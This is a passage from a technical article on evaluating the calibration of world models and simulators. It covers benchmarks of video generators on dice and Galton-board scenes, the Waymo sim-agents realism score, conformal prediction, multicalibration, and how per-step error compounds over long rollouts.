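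E-values can also test a single model. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, construct e-values that test whether the PIT is uniform. In their simulations, these tests detected errors about as well as existing methods that require a fixed evaluation period.

### Calibration without knowledge

A more basic weakness of testing a single model is that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can still become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998.

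The forecaster has to randomise. An opponent who can predict the forecast can make the event happen when the forecast is below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. A simple randomised procedure restricts the forecasts to 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and keeps a running total of the errors made with each value. Forecasts of 0 are never too high and forecasts of 1 are never too low, so either some value has a total error of zero, or there are two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low in total and the upper too high. The forecaster uses a value with zero total error if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the two neighbours at random, with odds in inverse proportion to the sizes of their totals. Whether or not the event happens, using one of the two would move its total towards zero and using the other would move its total away from zero. With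 these odds, the expected effects on the sum of the squared totals nearly cancel, provided that the outcome does not depend on the random draw. Gopalan and Hu report that the ECE of Foster and Vohra's method after T forecasts shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3).

Alvaro Sandroni generalised the result in 2003 from calibration to any test that a forecaster who knows the true process would pass with high probability after a finite number of observations. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a randomised strategy that passes with the same probability, whatever the process is. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew how nature chose the process could pass by stating the resulting probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that one randomised strategy works against every choice nature could make.

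A forecaster needs to see past outcomes to use these strategies, so a frozen world model cannot use them when it is tested on records whose outcomes it never receives. The results matter much more for a model that its operators keep recalibrating as data arrive, or for one that takes its own recent history as an input. Such a model's calibration on those data may show only that the adjustment works.

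The strategy for calibration fails when its forecasts are compared with those of a model that states the true probabilities. Under those probabilities, the expected ratio of any other model's likelihood to the true model's is at most 1, so the other model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being ahead by a factor of 20 or more. This holds for randomised forecasters too. If both models are poor, though, the comparison only identifies the less bad one. Proper scores also penalise a lack of resolution. The strategy doesn't guarantee resolution, and a forecaster without it can score no better than 0.2304 on the braking records.

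### Truthful calibration measures

Calibration measures have a related defect even when a forecaster sees no outcomes. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a measure truthful if forecasting the true probabilities minimises its expected value on a random sample. They show that no earlier measure had this property exactly. In one example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A model that forecasts them exactly gives each record a different probability. If ECE groups only identical forecasts, each group then holds one record, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. On 1,000 records, a model that always forecasts 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.013, and one that always forecasts 0.51, which is wrong on average, has about 0.015.

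In 2024 and early 2025, two groups designed approximately truthful measures for forecasts made one at a time. Hartline and colleagues then found an exactly truthful measure for a batch of independent outcomes. For each boundary between 0 and 1, an evaluator divides the forecasts into those below the boundary and those at or above it, sums stated probability minus outcome on each side, adds the squares of the two sums, and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The measure is the average of these values over all boundaries. For the five-bin table it is 0.00069. If the stated probabilities were right, its expected value would be about 0.00016.

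The measure is truthful because of how it handles chance. On one side of the boundary, with stated probabilities p_t and true probabilities r_t,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t(p_t-y_t)\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_t(p_t-r_t)\Big)^2+\sum_t r_t(1-r_t)$$

The last term is due to chance, and its sum over the two sides is the same wherever the boundary lies and whatever the model forecasts. Only the squared term depends on the forecasts, and it is zero when they are true. Ordinary binned measures divide each bin's squared sum by the size of the bin. The contribution of chance then depends on how many bins the forecasts occupy, so a model can reduce it by giving every record the same forecast.

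The measure is truthful, but it cannot replace a proper score. Suppose the observed frequencies in the five-bin table are the true probabilities. On 1,000 new records, the measure's expected value would be 0.00012 for a model that reports those probabilities and 0.00023 for a forecast that always gives the base rate. Both values approach zero as records accumulate, but the gap of 0.108 between the two expected Brier scores does not depend on the number of records.

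## How is a simulator tested when it gives only samples?

Many learned world models output samples but not probabilities. A video generator takes a starting image and a text instruction and returns a clip of what might happen next. A traffic simulator returns one possible set of movements for everyone on the road. An engineer can estimate either model's probabilities by running it many times with different random seeds and counting how often each outcome occurs. A real traffic situation happens only once, so the engineer can't estimate its probabilities this way.

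An engineer can test a simulator that gives only samples in three ways. They can use scenes whose true distribution of outcomes follows from symmetry or counting, such as the roll of a die. They can pool many comparable situations and compare the real outcomes with the simulated ones. Or they can fit a density to the samples for one situation and score the real outcome under it, as if the model had output that density.

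### Scenes with a known distribution

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators on nine scenes with known distributions. Two scenes show a Galton board, on which a ball falls through ten rows of pegs, goes left or right with equal chance at each row, and lands in one of 11 bins. Three scenes have two equally likely outcomes: a ball rolls into a Y-shaped fork, a person reaches a T-junction, and a double pendulum ends up left or right of its pivot. The other four use a die, the suit of a drawn card, a lottery with 20 balls, and the colour of a roulette pocket, which is green with probability 1/37. Sadeghi and colleagues checked the pendulum's 50% by simulating its equations of motion with slightly varied starting angles, and found a probability within 0.05 of one half over the length of the videos.

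For each scene, every model generated 32 videos from the same starting image and text, changing only the random seed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that also accepts images and video, labeled the outcome of each video three times, returning "null" when the outcome was unclear. The majority label was used as the video's outcome.

The benchmark reports scorability, the share of videos with a readable outcome, and calibration, the total variation distance between the outcome frequencies in the readable videos and the known distribution. For a short list of outcomes, this distance, which also appears in the harm inequality, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's observed frequency and its known probability. Veo 3.1 showed the same face in all 32 dice videos, so its distance is half of (5/6 + 5 × 1/6), or 0.83, the largest possible for a fair die. By chance, 32 rolls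 of a fair die would also give a distance of about 0.16 on average.

To separate error from chance, Sadeghi and colleagues use the chi-square test, which compares the observed count O of each outcome with the expected count E:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

The chi-square statistic for Veo 3.1's dice is 160, while a fair die would give a value above about 11 only 5% of the time. The test is sensitive to rare outcomes because it divides by the expected count. SeeDance-2.0 and Veo 3.1 were almost equally far from the known roulette distribution (distances of 0.12 and 0.11), but only SeeDance-2.0 failed the test, because 4 of its 27 readable videos ended on green when fewer than one was expected. Standard chi-square tables are unreliable for expected counts that small, so Sadeghi and colleagues drew 50,000 artificial samples from each known distribution to see how large the statistic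 gets by chance. They also corrected for running many tests at once.

| Scene | Distance from the true distribution | Models that failed the test | Distance detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galton board, photorealistic | 0.27 to 0.71 | 3 of 5 | 0.49 |
| Galton board, animated | 0.20 to 0.75 | 4 of 5 | 0.49 |
| Ball in a fork | 0.00 to 0.25 | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Person at a junction | 0.02 to 0.50 | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
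| Die | 0.28 to 0.83 | 6 of 6 | 0.26 |
| Card suit | 0.50 to 0.58 | 4 of 4 | 0.26 |
| Lottery | 0.40 to 0.95 | 4 of 6 | 0.22 |
| Roulette colour | 0.11 to 0.47 | 3 of 6 | 0.12 |

The table leaves out combinations with three or fewer readable videos. This excludes the pendulum for every model, because the rods usually bent or multiplied. Of the 44 remaining combinations, 28 failed.

The 16 passes are weak evidence of calibration. In the fork scene, a split of 22 to 10 narrowly passes, so a model that sends the ball left 70% of the time would pass in about half of trials. The last column gives the smallest distance the test detects in at least 80% of trials when the model puts its excess probability on one outcome, such as the central bin of a Galton board. A model could misplace almost half its probability in that bin and still pass fairly often.

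The models usually failed by concentrating on a few outcomes. On the Galton boards, most models sent far too many balls to the central bin, and HappyHorse-1.0 drew the same lottery ball in all 25 of its readable videos. The starting image explains part of this, since it shows the die with faces 1 and 5 visible and the models tended to favor those faces. SeeDance-2.0 ended on face 2 in 3% of its ordinary dice videos but in three out of five when the text specified that face, so it could generate the face but gave it too little probability.

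Calibration also depends on the sampling settings. For the dice scene with Cosmos3-Super, Sadeghi and colleagues lowered the guidance, which controls how closely a generator follows its instructions, from 9 to 1. The distance fell from 0.51 to 0.17, about what a fair die gives with that many readable rolls, but a third of the videos at the lowest setting were unreadable. A calibration result therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and an engineer who changes the guidance has to test again.

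### Does the distribution follow the scene?

In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems on 50 scenarios with 50 rollouts each. For 25 scenarios they could derive the true distribution, so they report calibration error as the total variation distance from it, times 100. A simulated fair coin that lands heads 70% of the time scores 20. For the other 25, such as a bowling ball hitting pins or a dog reaching for a toy behind a bar, they could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so they measure coverage, the share of possible outcomes that appear at least once.

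The average calibration error ranged from 20.5 for Cosmos 3 Super to 43.1 for HappyHorse, with a mean of 31.2 over the eleven systems. To estimate the error from sampling noise, Pu and colleagues replaced every readable outcome with a random draw from the true distribution. The mean error in these simulations was 8.33, and 99% of the simulated means were below 9.22. The errors of four models changed little when 100 rollouts were used.

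Coverage ranged from 42% to 72%. It is harder to interpret, since even a perfect model has a 61% chance of missing an outcome with a true probability of 1% in 50 rollouts. Coverage is also weak evidence of calibration. LTX-2.3 had the highest coverage, but only a quarter of its calibration scenes had the required 20 readable videos.

The most useful part for a world model is a set of eight paired scenes. In some pairs, the change between scenes should alter the outcome probabilities. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one that already leans left should always fall left. Wan2.2 made the upright pencil fall left in 16 of 49 readable videos and the leaning one in 27 of 46, so the probability moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. In other pairs, the change should have no effect, such as adding a sign next to a Galton board that suggests an outcome, but the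 outcome probabilities of several systems still shifted considerably. If the delivery vehicle's model had the same faults, its slip probability would rise too little on ice and change with the text on a billboard.

Pu and colleagues trained five versions of Wan2.2 on videos with different shares of left-falling pencils, but no version got both the leaning and the upright pencil right. With 80% left-falling videos in training, the leaning pencil fell left in all 50 generated videos, but the upright one also fell left in 48 of 49. Training changed how often pencils fell left overall and did not make the direction of the fall depend on the starting angle.

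The tests assume independent samples, so a developer who is free to choose the seeds could get a better score from the same model. A video generator starts from random noise, and Pu and colleagues drew this noise in groups of five so that the draws within a group differed more than independent draws would. Each draw on its own still had the usual distribution, so the model's probabilities for a single video did not change. Yet the average calibration error of LTX-2.3 fell from 30.1 to 19.9. The two averages cover slightly different sets of scenes, because only scenes with enough readable videos counted.

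### Misread and unreadable videos

Both benchmarks use a language model to read the outcomes. In CaliBench, its readings matched a human's on 152 of 162 videos (94%). In PAWBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash's readings matched those of a seven-person panel on 722 of 888 videos (81%), but only 59% of the time on videos where just three or four panel members agreed with each other.

If a judge misreads 19% of videos, it can shift the measured distribution by at most 19 points, which happens when every mistake goes the same way. Adding the 8 points of sampling noise gives 27, which is less than the 31 that Pu and colleagues measured. So misreading alone probably does not explain the result, but the margin is only 4 points. The 888 videos also include only those on which both the judge and the panel gave a clear answer, and the judge labelled another 136 on which the panel did not.

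Unreadable videos are a bigger problem, because measuring the distance on readable videos alone is fair only if readability is unrelated to the outcome. HappyHorse-1.0 produced 12 readable card videos with a distance of 0.50. Depending on what the other 20 would have shown, the distance over all 32 could be anything from 0 to 0.56. CaliBench's overall score avoids this by counting unreadable videos as errors. On that score a perfect model would get about 0, within 0.04 either way, and the six models got 0.39 to 0.65. If the unreadable videos are instead assigned the outcomes that most improve each model's score, the best model gets 0.08. All six remain miscalibrated, but their order changes. The treatment of unreadable videos probably also helps explain why Cosmos 3 Super has the lowest calibration error in PAWBench, which leaves them out, and the second-worst overall score in CaliBench.

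Discarding unreadable videos can make an upper bound on harm too low. Suppose the delivery vehicle collides in 20 of 1,000 simulated videos, and half of those collisions become too blurry to read, perhaps because the training data contained few crashes. An engineer who discards the unreadable videos will count 10 collisions in 990, about half the model's true rate. Counting every unreadable video as a collision gives a safe upper limit, but the limit is too high to be useful if a fifth of the videos are unreadable.

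### Do dice say anything about hazards?

A failure on dice is informative because dice, cards and roulette are textbook cases. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised their statistics should do better on them. If a generator keeps producing the same face of a die, there is little reason to treat the share of its videos in which a child steps off the kerb as a reliable probability.

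A pass is much less informative, because calibration on one scene did not carry over to another. HappyHorse-1.0 split the fork videos evenly, 15 to 15, but drew the same lottery ball every time. Sadeghi and colleagues leave to future work whether a good score on their scenes predicts realistic frequencies in ordinary footage. Both benchmarks test general video generators, so the results are not direct evidence about simulators built for driving.

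A harm bound needs the most evidence about rare events, but the scenes contain few of them. The closest thing to a hazard is the green pocket on the roulette wheel. The ball never landed there in HappyHorse-1.0's 31 readable videos, but a fair wheel would also miss green in 31 spins 43% of the time.

### Pooling real situations

Nobody can derive the distribution of traffic at a crossing, so a test on real streets has to pool records. The rank histogram does this using only samples, by pooling ranks.

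A cruder method pools the outcomes across situations. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) extracts features of driving behavior from real and simulated traffic and compares their distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. It also compares the rates of abnormal events over all moving road users. Like marginal calibration, this method doesn't check whether outcomes fit their situations, so a simulator could pass even if its cars drove fast near schools and slowly on empty roads. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, report that comparisons over a whole data set were not very sensitive in their experiments.

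### Scoring the one logged future

The challenge that Montali and colleagues designed scores each real outcome under the simulated distribution for its own situation. An entrant receives about one second of recorded traffic and a map, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for every road user present. The log contains only one real future, and the entrants' models may be unable to state its probability. The evaluators therefore reduce each future to simple features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object, and whether a collision occurs. For each feature they build a histogram from the 32 rollouts and look up the probability that it gives to the logged values. If x_t is the logged value at step t of T, and q̂ is the histogram, the likelihood for that feature is

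$$m=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\hat q(x_t)\Big)$$

The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods over features and scenes, and higher is better. Waymo's current rules page, *Sim Agents*, lists ten features, including a test for running red lights added in 2025.

The histogram does not record when each value occurred. If a car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another, even an exact copy of its trajectory gives each logged speed a probability of 0.5. In 2023, copies of the logs therefore scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. The best entry that year scored 0.645. Under the 2025 metrics, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.7855 for SMART-R1 and 0.7145 for its own model. These scores can't be compared with the 2023 ceiling because the features and their weights have changed. Waymo announces no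 formal contest for 2026 on its *Challenges* page but keeps the leaderboards open.

Cornelisse notes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the score. Starting from copies of the logs, she found that adding one collision to every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed it. She objects that a brief contact and a long pile-up count the same. But for a specification that forbids any collision, the harm inequality uses only whether each trajectory contains one.

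Her point about the data is more serious for a harm bound. In 5,000 sampled scenes, 4.2% of the logged trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, and she attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors. A driver that copied the logs but never collided or left the road would score 0.72 and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

Averaging the likelihoods over scenes can also favor a miscalibrated simulator. Take one vehicle per scene and let p be the share of rollouts in which it collides. The likelihood of the recorded outcome is p if the vehicle really collided and 1 − p if it did not, which equals 1 minus the absolute error of p. The average therefore rewards the same forecasts as the absolute error, which is an improper score. If the true collision probability is 2%, a simulator that collides in 2% of its rollouts has an expected likelihood of 0.961,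 while one that never collides has 0.980. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods would remove this incentive, but a histogram of 32 samples often contains no collision, and the score would then depend on the small constant that the evaluators add to empty bins.

Several entrants in 2023 filtered out simulated futures with collisions, which Montali and colleagues describe as trimming the tail of the distribution. The realism score can also favor the opposite error, too many collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained to imitate human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.68 and 0.725. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a training reward, so training can carry any faults in the score into the simulator.

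An engineer can score the samples directly with the CRPS or the energy score, without building a histogram. The engineer can also compare the number of collisions in the rollouts with the number in the logs. That comparison requires logs that contain real collisions, and Montali and colleagues acknowledge that their data set has few examples of rare driving events.

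## Does calibration on average hold in the situations that matter?

Suppose the delivery vehicle's model gives every trip a 2% chance of an emergency stop. In 10,000 held-out trips the vehicle makes 200 emergency stops, so the single point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. However, the 9,000 day trips had 90 stops, a rate of 1%, while the 1,000 night trips had 110, a rate of 11%. The model understates the night risk by a factor of 5.5, which the diagram doesn't show because it pools day and night trips.

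A harm bound for the average trip survives this error as long as one trip in ten takes place at night. It fails for an operator who opens a night-only service. It can also fail through the vehicle's own planning, because a planner that trusts the model sees no extra risk at night and may move deliveries there to avoid traffic. With half the trips at night, the overall rate rises to 6%. (Any new policy can change the mix of situations in this way, and engineers then have to reweight their records.)

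Write p(x) for the stated probability in situation x, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Calibration can then hold at different levels of detail:

- Marginal calibration: P(y = 1 | p(x) = v) = v, over all situations together.
- Group-wise calibration: P(y = 1 | p(x) = v, x in S) = v, for every group S on a given list.
- Fully conditional calibration: P(y = 1 | x) = p(x), in every single situation.

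The 2% model is calibrated only marginally, meaning on average across all situations. A model that assigned a probability of 1% by day and 11% at night would be calibrated for those two groups but could still be wrong about wet nights. Full conditional calibration would be ideal, but observed frequencies cannot establish it because few situations recur.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined the risk scores that health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The calibration error differed by race, and because the programmes select patients above a threshold, equally sick people could have unequal access to that care.

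### A guarantee on average

Conformal prediction is a method for putting an interval around a prediction so that the interval contains the outcome with a chosen probability. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, an engineer who wants 90% coverage for stopping distances proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a predictor of the stopping distance on one part of the data.
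2. Record the absolute error of its prediction for each stop in the other part, say 99 stops.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the margin. With n stops and a tolerated miss rate α, this is the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new stop, report the predicted distance plus or minus the margin.

If the new stop comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the real distance. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the records carries no information. A bad predictor makes the margin wide but does not invalidate the argument.

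This guarantee is only for marginal coverage, so it has the same weakness as the 2% model. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres by day and 1.5 metres at night. With a large sample, the margin is about 0.97 metres, which covers 95% of day stops and 48% of night stops. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25.

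No method can guarantee 90% coverage in every situation, whatever the distribution, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues restate this theorem, which Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. If situations vary continuously, the records almost certainly contain nothing from a tiny enough region around a given situation x. They therefore cannot exclude a world in which every stop in that region takes an absurd distance, such as 500 metres. To achieve 90% coverage in that world, the method must include 500 metres in its interval for x at least 90% of the time. The records look the same in the real world, so it must do so there too. The same holds for every other distance, so the expected length is infinite. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar results apply to the conditional mean, which for a yes-or-no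 event is the event's probability.

A weaker promise would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all stops, without saying which groups. An engineer can get this crudely by asking for 99% coverage overall. At most 1% of stops are then misses, and even if all of them fall in one group of that size, its miss rate is 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better. The picture changes once somebody names the groups, because the engineer can then run the procedure separately in each:

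| Method | Margin by day | Margin at night | Coverage by day | Coverage at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin, 90% overall | 0.97 m | 0.97 m | 95% | 48% |
| One margin, 99% overall | 2.47 m | 2.47 m | almost 100% | 90% |
| Separate margins, 90% each | 0.82 m | 2.47 m | 90% | 90% |

If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest margin of any sufficiently common group that contains the new stop. This works while the list of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. They show that once the list is rich enough to pick out almost any subset of the records, no method does better than the crude solution.

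### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model's probabilities to be calibrated within each of a collection of named groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to stop prediction algorithms from neglecting parts of a population. A model is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group, the true frequency among members with stated probability v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is α-calibrated on every one of them.

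Their algorithm corrects a model until it has this property:

1. Start with a probability of 1/2 for everyone, or with the output of an existing model.
2. Take a group and a narrow range of stated probabilities. The members of the group whose probabilities lie in that range form a cell. Skip it if it is very small.
3. Compare the cell's average stated probability with its observed frequency.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every probability in the cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
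5. Continue through all groups and ranges until a complete pass changes nothing, and then replace the probabilities in each range by their average.

We can run the algorithm on the 2% model with the groups "all trips", "day" and "night" and a tolerance of half a percentage point. For all trips, the stated and observed values are both 2%, so the algorithm changes nothing. For night trips, the stated value is 2% and the observed value is 11%, so the algorithm adds nine points. For day trips, it subtracts one. If the ranges are narrow enough to keep 1% and 11% apart, the next pass finds no error and the algorithm stops.

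It always stops, because every correction brings the probabilities closer to the true ones. Let a cell have m members with true probabilities r and stated probabilities p, and let g be the average of r − p. Adding g to each p reduces the squared distance by

$$\sum\big[(r-p)^2-(r-p-g)^2\big]=2g\sum(r-p)-mg^2=mg^2$$

This distance cannot fall below zero, and each correction reduces it by at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is limited. In the example, the average squared distance falls by 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.00081 for the night trips and 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00009 for the day trips. The expected Brier score falls from 0.0196 to 0.0187. A team that compared the two models by Brier score would see an improvement of less than 5% and might well skip the correction, although the original model's night risk was wrong by a factor of 5.5.

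The definition has two gaps that a safety engineer should close. Its tolerance α is absolute, so with α = 0.01 a model can assign a collision probability of zero to a group whose true probability is 0.9% and still satisfy the definition. For a harm event, the tolerance should be a fraction of the harm bound. The definition also exempts a fraction α of each group, and that fraction could contain the worst situations.

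Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration and requires only that the average stated probability in each group equals the overall frequency there. Suppose dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights are equally common. A model gives an event probabilities of 1%, 3%, 3% and 5% in those conditions, while the real rates are 2%, 2%, 2% and 6%. The average stated probability matches the average real rate for day, night, wet and dry trips, so the model is multiaccurate on those four groups. But the event happens on 6% of the night trips with a stated 5%, so the model is not multicalibrated on the same groups. This error shows up without listing wet nights as a group, because the model gives them a different probability from dry nights. If a model gives wet and dry nights the same probability, the engineer has to list wet nights as a group to separate them.

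### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many records a learner needs to produce a multicalibrated model with a target error ε, measured with ECE. Plain calibration takes about 1/ε² records, because a constant forecast of the base rate is enough. Multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. In the hardest cases, about 1/ε distinct situations have rates that increase in small steps, and a few groups are enough to force the model to get each rate right. Estimating one rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² records, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³.

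The number of groups affects the required sample size much less than the target error ε does. The upper bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 about triples it. For a small fixed number of groups, the rate returns to 1/ε² because the engineer can estimate one frequency for each combination of memberships. But G groups can have up to 2^G combinations, so at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this method needs fewer samples than the general one only up to about six groups.

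These results weight each group's error by its share of all cases. The error on night trips is nine points, but they are a tenth of the trips, so they contribute 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. The day trips also contribute 0.009. The 2% model would therefore meet a target of ε = 0.01. Limiting the night error to one point requires ε = 0.001, which raises the number of records needed at the general rate from about a million to about a billion.

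Those figures are for the worst case. An engineer who only has to distinguish day from night needs about 3,800 night trips to estimate an 11% rate to within one point at 95% confidence. Collecting that many takes about 38,000 trips in the normal mix, or fewer if the operator schedules extra night driving.

World models also predict features of a distribution that depend on each other, such as a mean and a variance. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that a variance on its own sometimes cannot be multicalibrated at all. Suppose the vehicle always stops in 8 metres on one street and in 12 metres on another. The variance is zero on each street, so a correct model states zero for both, but the variance of all its zero-variance stops together is 4. Stating the mean as well solves the problem, because the two streets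 then no longer share a forecast. The price for k such linked features is about 1/ε^(k+2) records:

| What the model must state | Records at ε = 0.1 | Records at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability, plain calibration | 100 | 10,000 |
| One probability, multicalibration | 1,000 | 1 million |
| A quantile and the average outcome beyond it | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Mean, variance and skewness | 100,000 | 10 billion |

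These orders of magnitude omit constants and logarithms, but they suggest that it is impractical to multicalibrate the full shape of a predictive distribution to high accuracy over a rich set of groups.

Checking a finished model is a different task from learning one. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, find that it takes about 1/(ε²γψ) records to measure the unweighted error in every cell (one group in one probability range) to within ε. Here γ is the smallest group's share of all cases, and ψ is the smallest share of a group that falls in one probability range. Each cell needs about 1/ε² records, but the smallest may receive only a fraction γψ of the total. With γ and ψ both 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about a million records. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a better statistical method would not remove this requirement.

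### Tests that try to tell the model from the world

More generally, the requirement is that an observer cannot tell the model's outcomes from real ones. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines this using a set of tests. Each test receives a situation and an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn with the model's stated probability, and returns 0 or 1. The model is outcome-indistinguishable if, for every test in the set, the probability of returning 1 differs by at most ε between real and modelled outcomes.

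For the 2% model, a test that outputs 1 for every emergency stop does so in 2% of both real and modelled trips. A test that outputs 1 only for emergency stops at night does so in 1.1% of real trips and 0.2% of modelled ones, so it detects the model's error for any ε below 0.009. If the set contained every possible test, the largest difference would be the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of situation-outcome pairs. A smaller set can detect fewer errors, and testing only the harm event is the extreme case.

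Dwork and colleagues classify tests by how much access they have to the model. Tests that use only situations and outcomes enforce multiaccuracy, and those that also use the stated probability for each case enforce multicalibration. Tests may also query the model about situations outside the records, or read its code. With query access, an auditor could raise the rainfall slightly in each recorded situation, find those where the stated probability jumps, and check the frequencies there. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, that in some cases a model must be far more complex than such tests to pass them. They conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those that courts use, should have query access and not just a file of past predictions.

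None of this recovers the true probability of a single case. A pattern too complex for any available test to detect looks random, and an engineer with the same limits can do no better than to forecast it as random.

### Who chooses the groups

When choosing groups, a safety case should start from a hazard analysis, although Gopalan and Hu write that the available data and computing resources dictate the choice. Safety engineers normally draw up this analysis before deployment. It systematically lists the ways a system could cause harm and the conditions that make each more likely. The vehicle's list would include night, rain, school closing time and steep streets, and each should become a group even if the records contain little of it. If they contain too little, the operator knows what to record next.

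A group must be identifiable before the outcome is known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a mayor who complains that forecasters were too pessimistic about her city's sunny days, although nobody could have distinguished those days from the rainy ones in advance. Similarly, an auditor who collects all the trips that ended in an emergency stop will always find that the model gave the stops too low a probability, but learns nothing from this. Multicalibration also requires that the model's inputs determine the group, which rules out a group defined by black ice that no sensor detects. An engineer can still check such a group afterwards, for instance from weather records, but cannot correct the model for it without giving the model new information.

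Small groups limit what any list of groups can cover. Split conformal prediction needs at least 999 records from a group to give a finite interval with 99.9% coverage. Multicalibration algorithms skip small cells, and Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) note in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that the skipped cells together hold only a small share of cases. That is reassuring for a lender, but most of the delivery vehicle's collisions may happen in those cells. Merging a rare group with a similar, more common one, such as black ice with packed snow, provides more records, but the result then depends on an engineer's judgment that the two are alike.

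One way to look for hazards that nobody listed is to have a computer generate the groups to test. With 20 yes-or-no attributes per trip, there are 77,520 groups that fix the values of four of them. Testing them all takes only about five times as many records as testing ten, provided the groups are not too small, because the data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that in general no method can avoid heavy computation. Even this search covers only combinations of recorded attributes, in situations the vehicle has encountered. If the vehicle mishandles a new kind of street barrier, no group will isolate the problem until the records include that barrier. An operator can restrict the vehicle to listed conditions and limit the harm bound to those, but the vehicle must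 then detect when it has left them.

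## Does one-step calibration carry over to long simulations?

An engineer may test a model only one step ahead and find it calibrated in every group on their list. But a harm bound covers a whole delivery round, and half an hour of driving takes 1,800 one-second steps. In a rollout, the model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions, so an error at one step changes the starting point for the next.

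### How the error adds up

Suppose that at every state the vehicle can reach, the model's distribution for the next state is within a total variation distance ε of the true one. Their overlap, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities, equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so it is at least 1 − ε at each step.

Let p_t and q_t be the true and modelled probabilities of step t along a trajectory. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of its steps, and the smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors:

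$$\sum_{\text{trajectories}}\min\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t,\ \prod_{t=1}^{n} q_t\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_{\text{trajectories}}\ \prod_{t=1}^{n}\min(p_t,q_t)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For the last inequality, sum over the final state first, which leaves a factor of at least 1 − ε, then over the state before it, and so on. The overlap of the two trajectory distributions is thus at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

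*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies the same argument to the distribution of the state after n steps. The table gives the largest distance the bound allows.

| Distance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

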